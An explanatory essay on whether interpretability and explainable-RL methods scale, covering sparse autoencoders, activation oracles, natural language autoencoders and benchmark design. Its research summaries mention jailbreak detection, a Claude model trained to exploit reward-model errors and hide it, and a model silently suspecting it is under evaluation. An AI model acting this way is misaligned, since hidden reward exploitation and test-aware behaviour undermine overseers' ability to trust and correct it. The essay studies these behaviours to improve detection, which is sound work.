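The comparison shows that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that autoencoders have found a model's real features. It doesn't show that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing, because the handicapped versions could still learn something. In one of them, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so training could still determine up to 1 − 0.8² = 36 per cent of its squared length. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about good scores. In many settings, autoencoders scored about as well on untrained language models with random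 weights as on trained ones.

A feature can be useful even if the model doesn't use it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful requests, using the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Their data included *jailbreaks*, text meant to get around a model's refusals, and the test set had jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

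An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders helped the researchers notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, so a probe could have learned to detect formatting instead of harm.

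The team gave lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, partly because other groups had also reported disappointing results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, for instance, finds that adding them to simpler probing methods does not consistently improve performance.

Sam Marks of Anthropic objected that this wasn't a fair test of the autoencoders. Even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not help a probe generalize, because a classifier that uses few concepts isn't necessarily better than one that uses many. That is a good objection to the probes limited to 20 features or fewer. But Smith and colleagues also trained an unrestricted linear probe on the autoencoder's approximation of the activations, and it too did worse on the new jailbreaks, apparently because the approximation had lost information from the original activations.

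Both sides agreed that sparse autoencoders can suggest hypotheses, but their other uses remain in dispute. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering a model's behavior. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda describes how the DeepMind team gave up on completely reverse-engineering models and turned to methods it can test on practical tasks with today's models. Linear probes are among the oldest and simplest of these methods. Google has since added probes to production versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

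### Learning signals in a language model

The *temporal-difference error* is the gap between an estimate and its target, the part of the Q-learning rule in square brackets. A tabular agent computes it explicitly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for it inside Llama 3, a Meta language model trained only to predict text.

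Their first task resembled the branching problem that Yau and colleagues used. Llama first chose left or right, which earned nothing, and then made a second choice, which earned a reward. It played 30 episodes in each of 100 runs, with all its earlier moves and rewards in the prompt. The first seven episodes of each run used random moves. The 70-billion-parameter version often learned the best policy, but the 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance. Q-learning predicted the larger model's choices better than a rule based only on immediate rewards, so those choices seemed to depend on later rewards too.

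Demircan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each of Llama's 80 layers. The feature that best matched the temporal-difference error was in layer 34 and had a correlation of 0.58 with it. When they set this feature to zero, the model earned less reward and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Setting the least correlated feature in the same layer to zero didn't have this effect.

The intervention matters because the correlation alone is modest. A correlation of 0.58 means the two quantities share about a third of their variance, and the researchers picked the best match from many features. The control is less convincing than it could be, since a rarely active feature would have little effect whatever it represented.

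The second task used a five-by-five grid. Llama read the moves and rewards of a Q-learning agent and predicted its next move. Its predictions were better with the true rewards than with random ones, so it was not merely copying sequences of moves. Removing four features, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the temporal-difference error, made its predictions significantly worse.

In the third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk through 15 connected places and predicted each next place. After about 100 moves, its predictions were as good as they could be. Some autoencoder features correlated strongly with the successor representation, the expected discounted number of future visits to each place. The quantity that belief maps record may therefore also arise in a language model that nobody trained to predict visits.

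These results show that an idea from tabular reinforcement learning also appears in a large network, but the problems were still small. Demircan and colleagues could compare Llama's features with the correct temporal-difference errors only because a table can hold every value in a 25-square grid. They also trained new autoencoders for each task, so the study doesn't show that Llama uses the same feature for this purpose across tasks.

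*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search to more realistic tasks, in which a model reasons toward an answer. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The value of an unfinished solution is then the probability that the model will finish it correctly. There are too many states to list in a table, but a researcher can estimate a state's value by having the model complete the same text many times.

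The paper's argument for neurons that track this value is based on an idealized form of reinforcement learning in which the policy and the value are mathematically related. The paper rightly presents this as motivation and not as proof. In that setting, the probability of an action depends only on its Q-value minus the value of the state. Adding 5 to both would leave the policy unchanged, so a model could choose good tokens without representing how likely it is to succeed, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does represent this.

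### Reward models with named outputs

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second network that scores responses. Some reward models score qualities such as helpfulness and safety separately, then combine those scores into one. This applies the reward decomposition of Erwig and colleagues to finished responses instead of future rewards.

Suppose one response scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total is the sum, the second response scores 0.3 higher, because it gains 0.5 in safety and loses only 0.2 in helpfulness. This explanation of the reward model's preference is exact for a network of any size. Unlike Q-values, the reward model's scores do not build up errors over time, because the model scores a complete response directly and does not learn one estimate from another.

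It is less certain that each output of the reward model measures the quality it is labelled with. If a developer trains the model only on which response people preferred overall, only the total of the outputs has to be right, so the output labelled "safety" may not measure safety. Similarly, Towers and colleagues did not recover the individual rewards when they trained only on the sum. Training each output on its own ratings partly fixes this, but if people tend to rate longer responses as more helpful, the output labelled "helpfulness" may partly measure length.

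A developer can test for this by changing one quality of a response at a time. For example, adding sentences that repeat its content should not raise the helpfulness score, and removing a dangerous instruction should change the safety score more than the style score. Atrey and colleagues used the same kind of test on saliency maps.

Even accurate labels would explain only the reward model. A language model trained on its scores might learn to exploit an error in them, and the reward model's outputs would not show this. The arithmetic of reward decomposition therefore applies fully to large models, but it serves the narrower purpose of explaining the reward model's scores rather than what an agent expects to happen.

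### Explanations in words

A more ambitious approach is to train a language model to describe activations in plain language. Like an explanation head, the model learns what to output from examples, so it can give fluent but wrong answers.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations, a task known as LatentQA. They inserted recorded activations at marked positions in a prompt, followed by a question such as whether the source text was positive. The models learned from about a million examples, in which they answered questions about a model's instructions, classified texts, or predicted the words before or after those whose activations were recorded. They were then tested on models with secrets, which they had not seen in training.

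In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 each gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The activation oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that read activations. In another test, the models had learned facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods. Given activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, the oracles for open models answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 per cent. Some of the errors may have occurred because the facts were not clearly present in the activations. But the oracles had not learned to indicate uncertainty, so they often gave an answer even when they had little evidence for it.

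A correct answer can also be misleading, because an oracle might reconstruct the original text from the activations and work out the answer from that text, without using any information about how the model processed it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this makes oracles hard to evaluate. It also finds faults in the standard training data and suggests supplying activations from several layers.

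### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Activation oracles need training questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Anthropic applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

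The method reproduced an earlier finding on a newer model. Researchers had found that Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes: after a line ending in "grab it", its activations already represented "rabbit" as a possible end for the next line. The descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations suggested the same plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, along with related words, and reconstructed an activation from each version. When they added the difference between the two to the model's activations, it stopped rhyming with "rabbit" about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is unusually direct evidence that a specific finding, and not just a research method, carried over from one production model to another.

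The descriptions also helped researchers trace a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model used it, as though the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

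However, many details in the descriptions are false. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a later test of the method, 64 per cent of claims about the general theme of Opus 4.6's input were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of claims about people and other named things and 24 per cent of claims about specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for repeated themes and check hypotheses by other means.

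The later test also shows that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Before the main training, the describer normally learns from summaries written by Claude. The testers had Claude write false summaries instead, and used them to train an autoencoder on Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters. Its explained variance was 0.68, close to the normal version's 0.70, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during the main training.

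One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and much of the activation can be rebuilt from that word. Similarly, a belief map can give the right Q-value from the wrong visits. Training measures error in the overall result, so parts that contribute little to it can be wrong.

This pessimistic result also comes from a small model. The testers used a fifth of the text that Anthropic used for the same model, and even their normal version produced far fewer plausible claims than the one for Opus 4.6. The false claims might be less of a problem in larger models or with more training. We can't tell from Anthropic's comparison, since the three Claude models had different training budgets, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

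Descriptions with many errors can still be useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated investigator a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers in an earlier study had trained to exploit supposed errors in reward models and to hide this. With the descriptions, the investigator could identify the cause of the model's behavior even without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The descriptions also depended on the layer. Those from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned the habits but not the reward model.

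The method can also reveal that a model suspects it is being tested even when it doesn't say so. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, the descriptions mentioned being tested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it in its output. Such descriptions became less frequent when the researchers steered the model away from thinking about evaluation and more frequent when they steered it towards it. The researchers warn that the percentages are useful for comparisons but don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

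*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, introduces another Anthropic method, the *Jacobian lens*, which does not use a learned describer. It calculates how a small change to an activation would affect the words the model produces at that point or later, averages this effect over 1,000 prompts, and lists the words that the activation makes most likely. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for instance, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

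The lens outputs only a ranked list of words, so it can't produce a made-up story. But it misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the model's layers. It also differs from the forecasts of explanation heads because it averages over many prompts, so it shows what an activation generally makes the model likely to output rather than what the model will output in the current conversation.

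## What would show that an explanation method scales

Most researchers who propose a way to explain agents don't compare it with other methods or test it with users. Saulières examined 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, selected up to 2024. Researchers compared the quality of their method's explanations with another method's in only 55 of these papers and ran a user study in 55, so at least 128 papers included neither. If nobody has measured how well a method explains a small agent, nobody can tell whether it explains a large one worse.

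### People, tasks and proxies

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of evaluation. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanation in their real work, such as finding a fault in a robot. In a human-grounded evaluation, people, often without special training, do a simpler task, such as predicting what a model will do or saying what change would make it do something else. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a proxy, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree.

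Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them. But an experiment on a small problem may not validate a proxy for a large one. For example, people can read the six-leaf tree for cartpole, but that doesn't show they can read a 1,024-leaf tree for a walking robot.

Researchers also need to choose a suitable question when they test explanations on people. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. They did better with the new method's explanations than with none, and about as well as with explanations written by human experts. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that predictions of the next action are easy to check but reveal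 little when an agent takes hundreds of actions to reach its goal. The robot on nine squares has a plan of only four moves, so one move is a quarter of it. In longer tasks, researchers can ask about the agent's overall goal, which requires training a separate agent for each possible answer. They can also ask about its next sub-goal, but researchers have not agreed on a definition of a sub-goal.

### A benchmark without people

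*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that score how important each input is to an agent's decision. One test sets the highest-scoring inputs to zero and checks how often the agent still chooses the same action. Another adds a little random noise to those inputs and measures how much the agent's output changes. If the scores are right, both changes should have a large effect.

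The table shows how two of the seven methods ranked on these tests. TabularLIME fits a simple model to the agent's behavior around one state. TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues introduced, trains decision trees to imitate the agent and then explains the trees.

| Game | Inputs | TabularLIME, zero test | TabularLIME, noise test | TabularSHAP, zero test | TabularSHAP, noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
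| Cartpole | 4 | 7th | 4th | 1st | 6th |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 5th | 1st | 1st | 5th |
| Flappy Bird | 12 | 3rd | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Dunk City Dynasty | 520 | 2nd | 1st | 1st | 4th |

On the zero test, TabularLIME was the worst method in cartpole but almost tied for best in Dunk City Dynasty, a commercial basketball game. Anyone choosing a method by its cartpole score would have rejected it. Its rank improved with the number of inputs, but four games that also differ in many other ways can't show that the number of inputs was the reason.

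The tests also have a flaw that doesn't depend on size. In cartpole, zeros describe a centred cart and an upright pole, so setting an input to zero replaces it with a safe-looking value instead of hiding it. The benchmark also scores single decisions, so it can't evaluate a forecast such as a belief map. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) similarly argues that recent evaluation frameworks mostly suit models that make one prediction at a time.

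Xiong and colleagues also describe using TabularSHAP on computer-controlled fighters in the game *Naraka: Bladepoint*, which kept attacking twice before using a special skill. TabularSHAP identified an input that marked the skill as unavailable, and engineers traced this to a bug in the game's interface. This shows the method can help with a commercial agent, but there was no comparison group, so we don't know whether the engineers would have found the bug as quickly without it.

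### Playing with half the colours hidden

*Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) tests methods that rank inputs by importance. It uses Connect Four, a game in which two players drop coloured pieces into a grid and try to line up four. Before each move, a method picks the half of the pieces it rates most important, and the agent sees the colours of only those pieces. The agent still sees which squares are occupied, so it can always make a legal move. Agents using different methods then play each other, and the one with the better method should win more often because it sees more useful information.

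Wäldchen and colleagues hid colours at random while training the agent, because a network can produce strange outputs for inputs unlike its training data. They cite an example from image recognition, in which other researchers searched for the few pixels that would keep a network classifying an image as "bird" when the rest were random. The selected pixels formed a bird's head that wasn't in the original picture.

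Winning in the tournament doesn't prove that a method's explanations are faithful. Wäldchen and colleagues collected 500 positions in which the agent was confident of a winning move, so the three pieces already in line were very probably its reason for choosing that move. One of the best methods in the tournament often picked other pieces that happened to indicate the same move.

The test would also be hard to use on larger agents. It requires training a new agent with some information hidden, and in Connect Four this agent won 66 per cent of games against a search program, compared with 93.6 per cent for an agent trained normally. Hiding pixels would be less effective than hiding colours because a network can often guess a missing pixel from its neighbours.

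### Whether two models share a mechanism

For explanations based on a network's internal workings, scaling can mean that a larger model has the same mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond:

- functional: they do the same job
- developmental: they appear at a similar point in training
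- positional: they are in similar layers
- relational: they interact with other components in the same way
- configurational: they occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activations

Trott tested two of these on attention heads that focus on the preceding token, using Pythia language models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random starts. At every size, the heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, though larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. But the layer containing the heads varied, even between models of the same size. A claim about when these heads appear would therefore carry over to another Pythia model much better than a claim about which layer they are in.

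Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't show that they have the same function in each model. Trott also deliberately chose a very simple mechanism. Even when a mechanism in one model corresponds to a mechanism in another, the explanation could be wrong, because researchers could misunderstand it in both.

### Good pictures and unchanged scores

Researchers often support an explanation method with a picture from an Atari game. They choose which moment to show, and readers who know the game can come up with a plausible explanation of the agent's behavior on their own. Earlier experiments with saliency maps showed that such explanations can fail when someone edits the game.

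In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from such explanations. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. A hundred people saw game screens with explanations and chose which of the four goals the agent had, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

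| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but the sentence helped them far less. When people were shown the saliency map, their most common answer was wrong for every goal.

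The expected rewards came from temporal reward decomposition. People identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5 per cent of the time, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals they averaged about 30 per cent. People may have been unable to read the expected rewards, so these scores don't show that the expected rewards were wrong. Some participants found the survey confusing, and everyone was shown an explanation, so we can't tell how much the game screen alone would have helped.

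An unchanged game score is even weaker evidence. A deep belief map comes from a separate network, so the agent would score just as well if the map contained random numbers. Embedded self-predictions affect the agent's choices, but the network that combines them can compensate for their errors. If the predicted fuel use were always double the true amount, that network could learn to halve it. The agent would then play well, but the explanation would show the user the wrong amount.

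### One task at four stages

A better test would keep the rules of a task the same and change one thing at a time. Suppose a robot moves around a five-by-five grid with three parcels and two chargers. It earns 2 points for each parcel and 10 for reaching either charger, which ends the episode. One move in ten fails and leaves the robot in place.

| Stage | What the agent receives | What is new | Source of correct answers |
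|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The number of its state, to look up in a table | Nothing | Matrix inversion |
| 2 | Its position and the remaining parcels, as numbers | A neural network | Matrix inversion |
| 3 | A picture of the grid | Pixels | Matrix inversion |
| 4 | A picture of a 40-by-40 grid with 30 parcels | Size | Simulation |

The small grid has 23 squares besides the chargers and eight combinations of remaining parcels, so it has at most 184 states and 736 state-action pairs. The large grid has about 1.7 trillion states.

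For a fixed policy, exact belief maps come from a single equation. Let P be a matrix whose entries give the probability that one state-action pair follows another, and let I be the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If H contains all the maps, one per row, then:

H = I + γPH, so H = (I − γP)⁻¹

The first equation is the one Lin and colleagues use for their predictions, with a separate feature for every state-action pair.

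A small case can be done by hand. Take the last two moves on the nine-square grid, right from the top-left square and right from the top-middle square, and let one move in ten fail. With γ at 0.9, the first move repeats with a discounted probability of 0.09 and leads to the second with 0.81. The second also repeats with 0.09. Then:

I − γP = [0.91, −0.81; 0, 0.91]

H = [1.099, 0.978; 0, 1.099]

The semicolons separate rows. Starting from the top-left square, the expected discounted number of attempts at the second move is 0.978. Each attempt has a 90% chance of earning 10 points, or 9 points on average, so the Q-value is 0.978 × 9 = 8.80. This is slightly below the Q-value of 9 if moves never failed.

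A computer can do the same for 736 pairs almost instantly. The network in stage 2 or 3 may learn a different policy from the table's, so researchers would have to record its choice in all 184 states and recalculate P. Each state must also have only one picture, because if the background varied, the agent's choice might depend on it, and recording one choice per state would no longer be enough.

Nobody could write down a full belief map for the large grid, so every stage should use the same short list of forecasts: visits to each quarter of the grid, parcels collected, and the chance of ending at each charger. On the small grid, researchers can calculate these exactly from P.

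Exact answers may also be possible in some tasks that aren't grids. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) describes a program that generates tasks with a known solution. The solution would give the correct values for the best policy, but finding the values for an agent that falls short of that policy would still require simulation.

### The cost of simulation

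At stage 4, researchers have to run the agent repeatedly from the same state and action and average the results. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. If the total reward has a standard deviation of 10 and the target standard error is 0.1:

number of runs = (10 / 0.1)² = 10,000

At 10,000 runs for each action in each state, testing four actions in each of 100 states would take 4 million runs. If each run lasted 200 steps and the simulator ran 10,000 steps per second, this would take about 22 hours. Halving the standard error would take four times as long.

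Comparing two actions adds the noise from both, so the standard error of the gap is about 0.14. Researchers could reduce it by making the same random failures happen after each action, which would cancel some of the noise. If the two results then had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error would fall to about 0.045.

Simulation noise also makes forecasts look worse than they are. With a standard error of 0.1, even a perfect forecast would appear to have a mean squared error of 0.01. Researchers should subtract this amount before comparing stage 4 with the exact stages.

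### Four measurements

Researchers should first measure the error of each forecast, separately for actions the agent chooses and actions it rejects. They should then divide that error by the typical difference between actions, because that difference determines how much error is tolerable.

Researchers should then check whether the explanation gets the sign of each contrast right. For example, if it implies that going up leads to more parcels than going right, they should check that this is true in the simulation. They should leave out cases where the true difference is too close to zero to determine its sign from the simulation. The explanation should score higher than a method that always gives the more common answer, which could itself score well above 50 per cent.

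Next, researchers should use the explanation to predict the effect of an intervention. If the explanation implies that the robot is going up to reach the northern charger, removing that charger should change its move, and removing the other one should not. Researchers can make similar predictions about changes to activations. Both tests need random changes for comparison, since random weights sometimes rerouted the Sokoban agent too. A separate belief map can be tested this way only by changing the environment.

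Finally, researchers should test whether the explanation improves people's forecasts. The question "Which charger will the robot reach?" has two possible answers on both grids, so a guess is equally likely to be right at each size. One group would see explanations, and another would spend the same time watching the robot. The questions should be about new states, because an explanation that shows the route to a charger would reveal the answer for the state it explains. If 50 per cent of answers were correct without explanations and 60 per cent with them, each group would need to give about 385 independent answers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

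A language model could screen methods more cheaply. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a language model uses a written explanation to predict an agent's decisions in unseen states of Crafter, an open-world game. This test can show that an explanation contains useful information, but people might still be unable to use it.

### Results that would favour each view

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about how models work should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. To meet these standards, researchers could write down the results they expect on the large grid before they run stage 4. They should also train each network several times and include a few grid sizes between the small and large ones, since results from only two sizes can't show whether a decline is steady or sudden.

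The view that methods carry over would gain support if explanation heads got the sign of contrasts right 95 per cent of the time at stage 2 and more than 90 per cent of the time at stage 4, with similar success on interventions and a similar benefit to people. Low average error alone wouldn't be enough, because the errors could be concentrated in the close decisions that people want explained.

Sceptics would expect methods to do well up to stage 3 and fail at stage 4, or the best method on the small grid to be among the worst on the large one. The stage at which a method fails helps to identify the cause. If agreement on signs fell to 70 per cent at stage 2, the cause would be the network rather than the size of the problem, and an experiment on 25 squares would have been enough to discover it.

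The case for reading activations would be stronger if probes predicted the effects of interventions on the large grid better than explanation heads did. A tabular agent has no activations, so this comparison can only start at stage 2. Researchers could also train some networks on a single layout and others on thousands, at both sizes. This would separate the effect of variety from that of size, which the CoinRun experiment couldn't do.

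The measurements could also conflict. If forecasts stayed accurate on the large grid but no longer helped people, researchers should change how they present the forecasts before retraining any network. If forecasts became inaccurate but still predicted how the agent would respond to interventions, that would be evidence that they were still faithful to the agent.
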